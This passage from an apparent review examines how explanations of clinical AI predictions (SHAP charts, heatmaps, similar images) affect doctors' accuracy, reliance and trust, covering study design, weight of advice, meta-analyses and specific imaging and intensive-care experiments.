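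Pardo and colleagues trained a mortality model on MIMIC-IV and applied it unchanged to three other databases. Its AUROC was 0.834 in eICU and 0.868 in Bern, but 0.489 in Amsterdam, which is no better than guessing and is the clearest failure in these studies. The researchers produced explanations only for models that performed well, so we don't know whether explanations of the failing model in Amsterdam would have looked wrong to a doctor. After local retraining, the most important inputs differed between the databases. In Amsterdam they were blood pressure, oxygen levels and a score for consciousness, while in eICU they were the type of admission and the consciousness score. Each database had its own retrained model and its own baseline, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the patients.

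## How can a study tell the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction?

A prediction may help doctors by itself, so a reader study of explanations needs three conditions: doctors working alone, doctors with the prediction, and doctors with the prediction and its explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two.

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to judge from MRI scans whether a brain tumour was a glioblastoma or a less aggressive type. Their average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The first increase was statistically significant, but the second was not (p = 0.35). Without the prediction-only condition, readers might have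 credited the heatmap with the whole six-point gain.

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers also need to separate the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Pooling all the neurosurgeons' decisions gives these results:

| Condition | Doctors correct when the model was right (670 decisions) | Doctors correct when the model was wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 576 (86.0%) | 50 (56.2%) |
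| With prediction | 612 (91.3%) | 42 (47.2%) |
| With prediction and heatmap | 616 (91.9%) | 43 (48.3%) |

The prediction helped when it was right and did some harm when it was wrong, as we would expect if doctors simply moved their answers towards the model's. A useful explanation would keep the gain in the first column and undo the loss in the second, but this explanation hardly changed either.

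### A worked example

An explanation can raise overall accuracy and still make clinicians worse at catching the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases. With the prediction alone, clinicians are correct on 72 of the 80 cases the model gets right and 10 of the 20 it gets wrong. With explanations, those numbers become 78 and 6. Their total rises from 82 to 84, so a paper could fairly report that explanations improved accuracy.

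Now suppose another hospital uses the same model, but its patients are different and the model is right on only 60 of 100 cases. If clinicians there respond to right and wrong predictions at the same rates, the explanations lower their accuracy:

| Condition | Correct when model is right | Correct when model is wrong | Total at first hospital | Total at second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 90% | 50% | 72 + 10 = 82 | 54 + 20 = 74 |
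| Prediction and explanation | 97.5% | 30% | 78 + 6 = 84 | 58.5 + 12 = 70.5 |

The explanations add 7.5 percentage points when the model is right and subtract 20 points when it is wrong, so they help on average only if the model is right more than about 73% of the time. Clinicians at the second hospital might learn to distrust the model, but only after they notice its mistakes, and their distrust would change these figures.

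If the study at the first hospital reported only the two totals, the second hospital would have no warning. With all four rates, it could estimate the effect by combining them with the results of its own validation of the model.

### Who sees which cases, and in what order

In Jin and colleagues' study, each neurosurgeon judged a scan unaided, then again after seeing the prediction, and a third time after seeing the heatmap. The scans came in random order, but the heatmap always came last. This design lets the study compare the same doctor on the same scan, but a third look also gives the doctor more time to think, which might improve accuracy without any heatmap. The order could also hide a benefit of the heatmap, since a doctor who has already given the same answer twice may be reluctant to change it.

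A study can separate the two effects by showing one group of clinicians only the predictions and another group the predictions with explanations. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, all the clinicians first made a diagnosis without help. One group then saw the model's predictions and probabilities, while the other also saw heatmaps and scores for regions of the face. Both groups got a second look, so that can't explain a difference between them. The unaided diagnoses also show whether one group was better to begin with.

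Researchers should assign clinicians to such groups at random. If clinicians could choose, those who like technology might pick the explanations, and they might also be younger or less experienced. Even with random assignment, separate groups need more participants, because differences in skill between clinicians can hide a small effect.

A compromise is to show each doctor some cases with explanations and different cases without. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an experiment in which each physician received advice on eight chest X-rays. Four of the X-rays, picked at random, had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. Without random selection, the easier X-rays might all have had arrows.

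This design can't prevent carryover, in which one condition affects how people behave in the next. A doctor who sees a heatmap highlight a corner of an X-ray may distrust the model for the rest of the session, including on cases without a heatmap. The two conditions would then look more alike than they are.

The choice of cases matters too. Jin and colleagues picked 25 scans on which the model's accuracy (88.0%) was close to its accuracy on the full test set (90.5%). This makes the overall accuracy more realistic, but the model was wrong on only three scans. All 89 decisions in the right-hand column of the first table therefore concern the same three patients. The researchers question the recorded diagnosis for one of them.

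Researchers can include more of the model's mistakes to measure how doctors respond to them. The overall accuracy will then be lower than a hospital should expect, so they need to report the results for right and wrong predictions separately. Some researchers invent the model's answers so they can choose exactly when it is wrong, but doctors may find invented mistakes easier or harder to spot than real ones.

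### How many readers?

Doctors vary a lot in how they respond to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, average accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with predictions alone. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

A small study could easily miss a difference like this. If the true effect is the size these researchers found, a standard calculation shows that a study with ten readers has about a 13% chance of a statistically significant result, and that it would take about 95 readers to raise the chance to 80%. A small study that does find a significant effect will probably exaggerate it, because with so few readers only an unusually large observed difference can reach significance.

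Having each reader judge more cases helps, but it can't fully replace adding more readers. A hundred decisions by one dermatologist are good evidence of how that dermatologist decides, but little evidence of how others would. Similarly, a hundred dermatologists' judgments of a single wrong prediction are little evidence of how they would handle other mistakes.

### Weight of advice

When doctors estimate a number, such as a risk or a dose, researchers can measure how far the advice moved them. The usual measure is

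weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates that a patient's heart pumps out 50% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. The model's estimate is 30%, and the doctor then changes their estimate to 35%. The weight of advice is (35 − 50)/(30 − 50), or 0.75, because the doctor moved three-quarters of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that the doctor adopted it.

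People's final answers alone can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that people can end up close to a model's prediction either because they moved towards it or because they were already there. If the model's estimate is 30% and two doctors both finish at 32%, one may have started at 50% and moved 90% of the way to the model's estimate, which is a weight of 0.9. The other may have started at 32% and not moved at all, which is a weight of 0.

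A high weight of advice is good only if the advice is right. The first doctor's weight is 0.75 whether the move from 50% to 35% made the estimate better or worse. If a precise scan later shows that the heart pumps out 30%, the move cut the error from 20 points to 5. If the scan shows 50%, the move turned a correct answer into an error of 15 points.

Doctors may also give advice more weight for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative-care clinicians to estimate patients' chances of surviving two weeks. All of them received the same advice, but the researchers told half that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from another clinician. The first group gave the advice an average weight of 0.44, and the second group 0.31. An attractive chart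 might similarly increase the weight doctors give to advice without helping them judge whether the advice is right.

The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so Bruun and colleagues left those answers out. When the two are close, small changes can give extreme weights. For example, a doctor who moves from 31% to 28% after advice of 30% gets a weight of 3. Bruun and colleagues counted any value above 1 as 1.

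An average weight can also be misleading, since 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice or that half the people adopted it and half ignored it. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), participants changed their first answer in only about a third to a half of responses. The paper reports accuracy before and after the advice alongside the weights, which is safer than reporting the weights alone.

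To test an explanation, researchers can measure how far clinicians move toward the model's advice (the weight of advice) with and without the explanation, separately for right and wrong advice. A good explanation should make clinicians give more weight to right advice or less weight to wrong advice. If it increases both weights by the same amount, it has made the model more persuasive, and whether that helps patients depends on how often the model is right.

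### Why ratings are not enough

Asking doctors whether they trust an explanation or find it useful is much easier than measuring their accuracy. Ratings can show that a chart is confusing or that nobody would use it, but not whether it improves decisions.

If each case in the worked example has only two possible diagnoses, clinicians at the first hospital agree with the model on 82 of 100 cases without explanations and on 92 with them. At the second hospital, agreement rises from 74 to 86.5. Clinicians at both hospitals would probably say that the explanations increased their trust, but their accuracy rises at one and falls at the other.

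Doctors' ratings of an explanation may not match its effect on them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. Ratings can also fail to show a benefit. In the chest X-ray experiment, the arrows made non-radiologists more accurate but not more confident in their diagnoses.

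Reviews show that researchers often measure trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, covers ten studies up to March 2023 that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, three found no effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation. None had a low risk of bias. One relied on two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part.

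*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 user studies. It lists 29 papers that assessed trust, 23 that assessed how well people performed the task, and two that assessed reliance, defined as willingness to hand control to the machine. Its definition of performance covers people using "prediction+explanations", so those 23 papers didn't necessarily separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer.

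In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 31 studies of clinical decision support, which typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally raised trust and confidence in diagnoses but often increased mental effort. Busy doctors may accept the extra effort if their decisions improve, but showing that improvement again requires measuring accuracy.

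### A review of 51 imaging studies

The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* gives the most detailed count for medical images, covering 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had 10 clinicians. The reviewers rated 31 of the studies at high risk of bias, a rating they automatically gave to any study with fewer than 10 clinicians. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary.

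For each outcome, the reviewers counted how many of the studies that measured it explicitly had positive results:

| Outcome | Studies measuring it | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Accuracy or decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The results are best for usefulness, which studies mostly measured with ratings, and worst for safety. Of the six safety studies, two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Six studies are too few for a reliable percentage. The small number is also a problem because checking a model's mistakes is one of the main reasons for explaining its predictions.

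The 68% for accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the reviewers accepted two baselines, clinicians without explanations and clinicians without any AI. A study that used the second baseline could count as positive because the predictions helped, even if the explanations did not.

The reviewers give Jin and colleagues' study as an example of a positive effect, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. That rise combines the effects of the prediction and the heatmap. Later in the same review, they write that the heatmap added no significant improvement to the prediction. Both statements are accurate, but only the second is about the explanation alone. It isn't clear how many of the other 22 positive studies also combine the two effects, so the 68% doesn't measure how often explanations improve accuracy.

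The reviewers conclude that similar cases and other example-based explanations look more promising than heatmaps. They call a study of 118 people their strongest evidence because it randomly assigned participants to three kinds of explanation and calculated the necessary sample size beforehand. The review is about clinicians, but the participants were not medical experts, and the results the reviewers cite concern understanding, trust and satisfaction. The study is good evidence that lay people preferred one kind of explanation, but much weaker evidence about doctors' diagnoses.

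### Haag's meta-analysis

A meta-analysis can avoid the problem with the two baselines by analysing them separately. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, did this for 33 experiments from many fields, including medicine. In each experiment, people chose between options in tasks that had a right answer. Haag excluded 82 articles because they had no suitable control group, and another 47 mainly because the same people had worked under several conditions, so one condition could have affected their performance in the next.

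Haag measured effects in standard deviations, which allows comparison between different tasks. Predictions with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with predictions alone. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, close to what Jin and colleagues found, these effects are about 4 points and 0.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction.

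Even the small extra benefit is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.16, and the estimate depends on the quality of the studies:

| Risk of bias | Extra effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The effect in studies with a low risk of bias was not statistically significant. When Haag removed only the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). But in studies that compared predictions plus explanations with no help, the effect was larger where the risk of bias was low (0.62) than where there were some concerns (0.37), so weak studies can't explain the combined benefit.

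Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation. The extra effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which inputs mattered, such as SHAP plots and heatmaps, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the prediction to change. These results don't support the imaging review's preference for examples, but the estimates for examples and counterfactuals are imprecise, and doctors reading scans may differ from people doing other tasks.

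An average effect close to zero could mean that explanations rarely change anything, or that they help when the model is right and do harm when it is wrong, as in the worked example. Haag's measure doesn't separate these possibilities because it combines all the decisions into one accuracy score. Haag also could not test whether the effect depended on how accurate the models were, partly because many studies did not report the necessary figures.

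## What do clinicians do when they are shown SHAP explanations?

SHAP explanations can make clinicians follow a model's advice more closely, but there is little evidence that this improves their decisions. Most experiments on risk scores and treatment advice measured how far clinicians moved towards the advice or how much they liked the explanation, and few checked whether the final decision was right.

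### Ordering blood before surgery

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients described in short written cases, before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice came in three versions: the result alone, the result with a SHAP explanation, or the result with SHAP and an explanation in clinical language. Each version covered six cases, and the researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour one version.

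The average scores rose at each step:

| Measure | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Clinicians who saw explanations were more eager to use the system and more confident in using it, but they didn't find it less complex or feel less need for technical help.

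The study's abstract doesn't mention any wrong advice or any measure of whether the final orders were correct. The results therefore show that explanations made the advice more persuasive, but not that they improved decisions. Suppose a surgeon plans to order 4 units of blood and the system recommends 2. With the average weights in the table, the surgeon would order 3 units after seeing only the result and about 2.5 after seeing the full explanation. Compared with seeing only the result, the full explanation roughly halves the error if the patient needs 2 units, but makes it about 50% larger if the patient needs 4.

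It is also unclear how much of the effect came from explaining the model. The third version added medical reasoning, which might have persuaded clinicians even if it had come from a textbook. No group saw the clinical explanation without the SHAP chart, so we can't tell whether the chart added anything to it.

Trust and acceptance were correlated across the study, but in surgical departments trust rose without a statistically significant rise in acceptance. Average trust there rose from 25.1 when clinicians saw only the result to 30.9 when they saw the full explanation, while the weight of advice, which measures acceptance, rose from 0.48 to 0.58. In emergency departments, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83. These subgroups are small, but *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes similar evidence from a study of 223 dermatologists, in which self-reported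 trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on a model.

### Choosing insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The clinicians chose first without help, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. At least a week passed between rounds, and the researchers didn't tell the clinicians that the cases were the same. Three specialists agreed on a reference dose for each case.

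| Measure | No help | Dose advice | Dose advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The dosing error was significantly lower with the full system than with no help, but neither adding the advice nor then adding the explanation reduced it significantly. The study doesn't show that the explanation improved doses more than the advice alone. Clinicians also always saw the explanation last, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the cases for a third time. Only the junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience, became significantly more accurate.

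Clinicians' confidence rose significantly as soon as they saw the recommended dose, although their accuracy had not significantly improved. Their confidence rose again when they saw the explanation. Senior clinicians also became more confident, though their accuracy changed little.

The explanations came from the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index, a method related to SHAP that gives separate credit to pairs of inputs. In the earlier example of a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, it would assign 15 percentage points to lactate, 10 to blood pressure and 15 to the combination. SHAP would split those last 15 points between the two inputs.

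He and colleagues then adjusted the explanations to fit medical knowledge. For one patient, the previous day's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose. That makes no medical sense, so the researchers added a rule, and in the new explanation the combination raised the dose.

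But the rule changed only the explanation, not the model that calculated the dose. If the model did lower the dose for that reason, the original explanation had revealed a fault that the new one hid. Once all the rules were in place, the overlap between the explanations' top ten factors and those chosen by specialists had risen from 58.6% to 80.6%, which made the explanations more plausible but not necessarily more faithful to the model.

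The researchers also tested whether clinicians paid attention to the content of the explanations. In ten cases, they made the explanations medically wrong by shuffling the contributions among the inputs, and didn't tell the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians read the explanations. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may mean only that clinicians became less confident, which would be a sensible reaction to a wrong explanation.

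### Earlier experiments in intensive care

In 2023, a team at Imperial College London found that explaining a model's advice did not increase its influence on doctors' prescriptions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors each chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients with sepsis. For each patient, a doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a model's suggested doses, or the model's suggested doses with an explanation. The explanation was a simple ranking of the inputs that mattered most to the model, similar in purpose to a SHAP chart.

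The researchers compared these prescriptions with the ones doctors wrote for the same patients without advice:

| What doctors saw | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Model's suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| Model's suggestion and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the changes in the last two rows were statistically significant. There is no agreed correct dose for these patients, so the experiment measured influence and not accuracy.

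Doctors rated the explanations low for usefulness, with trainees giving them an average of 2.22 out of 5 and consultants 1.97. Several doctors commented that the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. The researchers also suggest that the advice alone may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go. Either the doctors' low opinion of the explanations or this limit could help explain why SHAP was associated with a higher weight of advice in the blood-product study but the explanation had no such effect in this study.

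The same team then ran a more realistic test, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report the results for 38 doctors, who each treated six simulated patients. The researchers invented the model's advice and made it dangerous for two of the six. Doctors said they would stop the recommended treatment in 83% of the unsafe cases and 29% of the safe ones. In 92% of the unsafe cases, they said they would either stop the treatment or ask for a senior opinion.

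This result is reassuring about the doctors, but it doesn't show that explanations help, because there was no comparison without them. Every screen showed four explanations, including a list of the most important inputs and a set of similar past cases. The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme, yet some doctors still moved towards them. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice.

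Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the doctors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues found that these doctors looked at the model's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm this difference.

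Looking more closely at the explanations might not have helped, because for each patient the researchers used the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe advice. Nothing in them showed that the dose was dangerous. Doctors still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, and their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at each one.

### Can people read a SHAP chart?

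One reason an explanation might not affect decisions is that clinicians don't understand it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) examined this possibility after an experiment in which British general practitioners used QCancer, a tool that estimates the risk of cancer. In that experiment, a chart showing how much each factor contributed to the estimate did not increase the doctors' trust in the tool or their use of its advice. Similarly, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) found that adding an explanation to a model's output did not significantly improve clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

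Rago and colleagues tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students on QCancer's predictions for invented patients. They compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which changes one input to a healthy baseline value and reports how much the prediction changes. For example, difficulty swallowing accounted for 30.8 percentage points of a 65-year-old woman's predicted risk of 31.9%, so the model would have predicted a risk of about 1% without that symptom.

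That is easy to put into words, but the contributions don't sum to the prediction. The six shown for this woman total about 108 points, because several of her symptoms raise the risk much more in combination than alone. SHAP's numbers do add up, but each is an average over many combinations of inputs. Rago and colleagues found no wording for this that was both readable and accurate, so they showed SHAP only as a chart.

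Participants rated how well they understood each explanation, from 0 to 10:

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Among the public, the format mattered more than the method. Members of the public rated the SHAP and Occlusion-1 charts about the same, but rated text a point higher than a chart of the same numbers. The students' results are less clear, because they rated the Occlusion-1 text and chart about equally, yet only the text scored significantly higher than the SHAP chart. The study therefore gives stronger support for using written explanations with patients than with doctors.

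The researchers also tested whether participants understood the percentages in an explanation by asking them to choose the correct meaning from four descriptions. For SHAP, a typical medical student had about a 24% chance of choosing correctly, no better than guessing. The figure for Occlusion-1 was about 39%, though the difference between the methods was not significant. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too hard. But 86% of the students had correctly named the most important input for at least three of their four cases, so most could find the longest bar in a chart without knowing what its length meant.

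### What clinicians like and what they can use

Clinicians often prefer SHAP when researchers ask them to choose among explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 12 of 15 heart specialists and other staff ranked a SHAP chart first, ahead of a table of hypothetical changes and a short rule. SHAP was also the favourite of the ten clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a study of covid-19 patients.

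Clinicians also tend to like additions to a plain SHAP chart. For *CHiRPE* (2026), a system that analyses clinical text, experts gave the highest ratings to charts of symptoms with a written summary. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh preferred SHAP combined with rules in 30 of 42 responses. Their preference was weaker in the most complex case, where six of the 14 chose SHAP alone.

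The best format may depend on the task. When 206 clinicians compared three ways of drawing SHAP values for a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will need a breathing tube, they rated a colour-coded grid more useful than a bar chart. That model used seven hours of measurements, so clinicians had to follow changes over time. The heart specialists saw a single set of blood tests, and many praised the bars for giving a quick overview.

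None of these preferences shows that clinicians understood the charts or would make better decisions with them. In the heart study, seven of the 15 participants were unsure at some point what the SHAP chart's values meant, even though the interviewers had briefly explained how to read it. Nine spoke positively about the chart as a source of information about the model's accuracy, although SHAP charts contain no such information. The model was built from the records of 118 patients, and its developers say it is not adequate for clinical use, but its chart would look as convincing as one from a better model.

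One cardiologist said of the chart, "I'd factor this into medication dosing", but a large SHAP value doesn't make a measurement a treatment target. Some participants noticed this kind of problem in the table of hypothetical changes. Another cardiologist pointed out that a suggested sodium level was incompatible with life and warned that the table might prompt an inappropriate blood transfusion.

Clinicians may also want explanations they can't use. Researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy about a planned model for the early detection of cachexia, a dangerous wasting of the body, in people with lung cancer. Seven called an explanation essential and four called it nice to have. The researchers then showed them a SHAP explanation for an imaginary patient, based on scan measurements of muscles, fat and organs such as the pancreas.

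Seven of the clinicians said they were familiar with all the listed measurements, though some turned out to know little more than the names. Ten said they could not use the explanation to judge whether the model's recommendation was valid. The two who said they could both worked in nuclear medicine, where doctors interpret such scans but don't usually treat the patients. Several of the others had wanted an explanation partly to tell patients why they needed treatment. One nuclear medicine specialist said other doctors mostly read only the conclusion of a report, and the researchers inferred that those doctors would probably miss an explanation elsewhere in the report.

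## Do explanations of medical images improve diagnosis?

Doctors who can already see a model's prediction usually become only slightly more accurate, if at all, when they also see an explanation. Four studies give figures with and without the explanation, each using a different kind. Jin and colleagues gave neurosurgeons heatmaps of brain scans. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists saw named features, outlined on the image, that supported a diagnosis of melanoma or a harmless mole. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, used boxes to mark suspicious areas on retinal images from people with diabetes. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, showed clinicians similar past images to help them estimate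 how far along a pregnancy was from an ultrasound scan.

| Readers | Images per condition | Explanation | No help | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | 25 | Heatmap | 82.5% correct | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 6 ophthalmologists | 60 | Boxed regions | 61.1% correct | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| 76 dermatologists | 16 | Named features | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
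| 10 pregnancy-scan clinicians | 65 | Similar images | Average error of 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

The explanations added between 0.8 and 2.8 percentage points of accuracy, and cut the average error in dating a pregnancy by 1.4 days. Only the dermatologists' gain was statistically significant. The predictions helped much more. For example, they added 14.7 points to the ophthalmologists' accuracy and cut the dating error by 7.8 days.

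### Some readers improve and others get worse

Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring parts of the fetus, such as the head, and comparing the measurements with a growth chart. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age by eye from an image of the head, which none of them had trained to do. They first worked alone, then with the model's estimate at least a day later, and then with both the estimate and its explanation after at least another day. The explanation matched parts of the scan to parts of images from the model's training data, on the reasoning that a fetus is probably at 30 weeks if it looks like fetuses in the training data at 30 weeks.

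With the explanation, six of the pregnancy-scan clinicians improved and four got worse. One clinician's average error fell by 7.1 days, another's fell by only 0.2, and a third's rose by 4.6. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved, with a correlation of 0.74. In the intensive-care experiment at Imperial College London, by contrast, doctors' ratings of the explanations were unrelated to the explanations' influence. A hospital couldn't use the pregnancy-scan results to decide who should see explanations, because the clinicians gave their opinions only after they had finished, and nothing recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

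Some of the improvement may have come from following the model more closely. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at the model's estimates. Their agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

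Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether clinicians relied on the model appropriately. Because a numerical estimate is rarely exactly right, they compared the model's error with the clinician's own unaided error on the same image. They counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when the model was closer to the truth, or didn't move towards it when the clinician was closer. Clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the explanation, which is not a significant difference. Their confidence rose significantly, but only from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5.

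### Mild disease and reading time

The retina model, like the chest X-ray model MedicalPatchNet, scores small patches of an image and combines the scores, so its explanation is part of its calculation. The ophthalmologists saw boxes around up to 12 of the highest-scoring patches. In a separate check on 65 images, 96% of the boxed regions contained damage that ophthalmologists had marked. The boxes were therefore fairly faithful to the model's calculation and medically plausible, so poor explanations are unlikely to be why the overall gain was small.

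The gain was uneven across grades of disease:

| Retina | No help | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate disease | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |

(The figures for moderate disease follow from the study's overall accuracy.)

The boxes appeared to help with mild disease, which is the hardest to see. Djoumessi and colleagues emphasise that ophthalmologists were significantly more accurate on mild disease with the boxes than with no help, while the prediction alone brought no significant improvement. But accuracy with the boxes was not significantly better than with the prediction alone (p = 0.13). The test also treated all the decisions as independent, although the same six people made them, so it doesn't account for how differently ophthalmologists may respond to the boxes.

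The pattern could also arise because a box draws attention to something suspicious, making doctors more likely to call any eye diseased. That would raise accuracy on mild disease and lower it on healthy eyes. Accuracy on healthy eyes did fall, but by only three decisions out of 120, which could easily be chance.

The clearest benefit was speed. Ophthalmologists averaged 15.9 seconds per image with the prediction alone and 11.7 seconds with the boxes, a highly significant difference, but their confidence hardly changed. They seem to have done the three tasks in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the speedup, although they got no faster between the first task and the second.

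Other explanations haven't saved time. The clinicians dating pregnancies took 17.2 seconds per image with the estimate and 19.6 with the explanation, but the difference wasn't significant. Dermatologists' eyes stopped more often when the screen included an explanation, averaging 16.7 stops instead of 14.2 in cases where they agreed with the model. This may be because boxes on an image narrow the search, while similar images and named features give the doctor more to look at.

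*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* tested three radiologists on 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with them. With heatmaps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. But they had already read the same images once, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. The heatmaps may also have been their first sight of what the model suspected, in which case that information, rather than the explanation, could have helped. These problems and the small number of readers make the study much weaker evidence than its reported gains would otherwise be.

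### Why the heatmaps changed so little

The neurosurgeons rarely changed their answers after seeing a heatmap. They changed 44 of 759 answers after seeing the prediction, 36 of them for the better. When they then saw the heatmap, they changed only 13 more, nine for the better and four for the worse.

Jin and colleagues compared 16 explanation methods and chose SmoothGrad because it was the most faithful to their model. They think its heatmaps failed because they marked the important regions without describing any clinical feature or giving a reason. A neurosurgeon who disagrees with the model about what a tumour's appearance means already knows where the tumour is, so a heatmap showing its location doesn't help resolve the disagreement.

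Many of the neurosurgeons also had little interest in the heatmaps. When asked before each heatmap whether they wanted to see it, 23 of the 35 surveyed said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. Five never wanted one and three always did. The neurosurgeons were more likely to want a heatmap when they disagreed with the prediction, so a hospital could reasonably offer heatmaps on request instead of displaying them every time.

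### When more explanation made doctors less accurate

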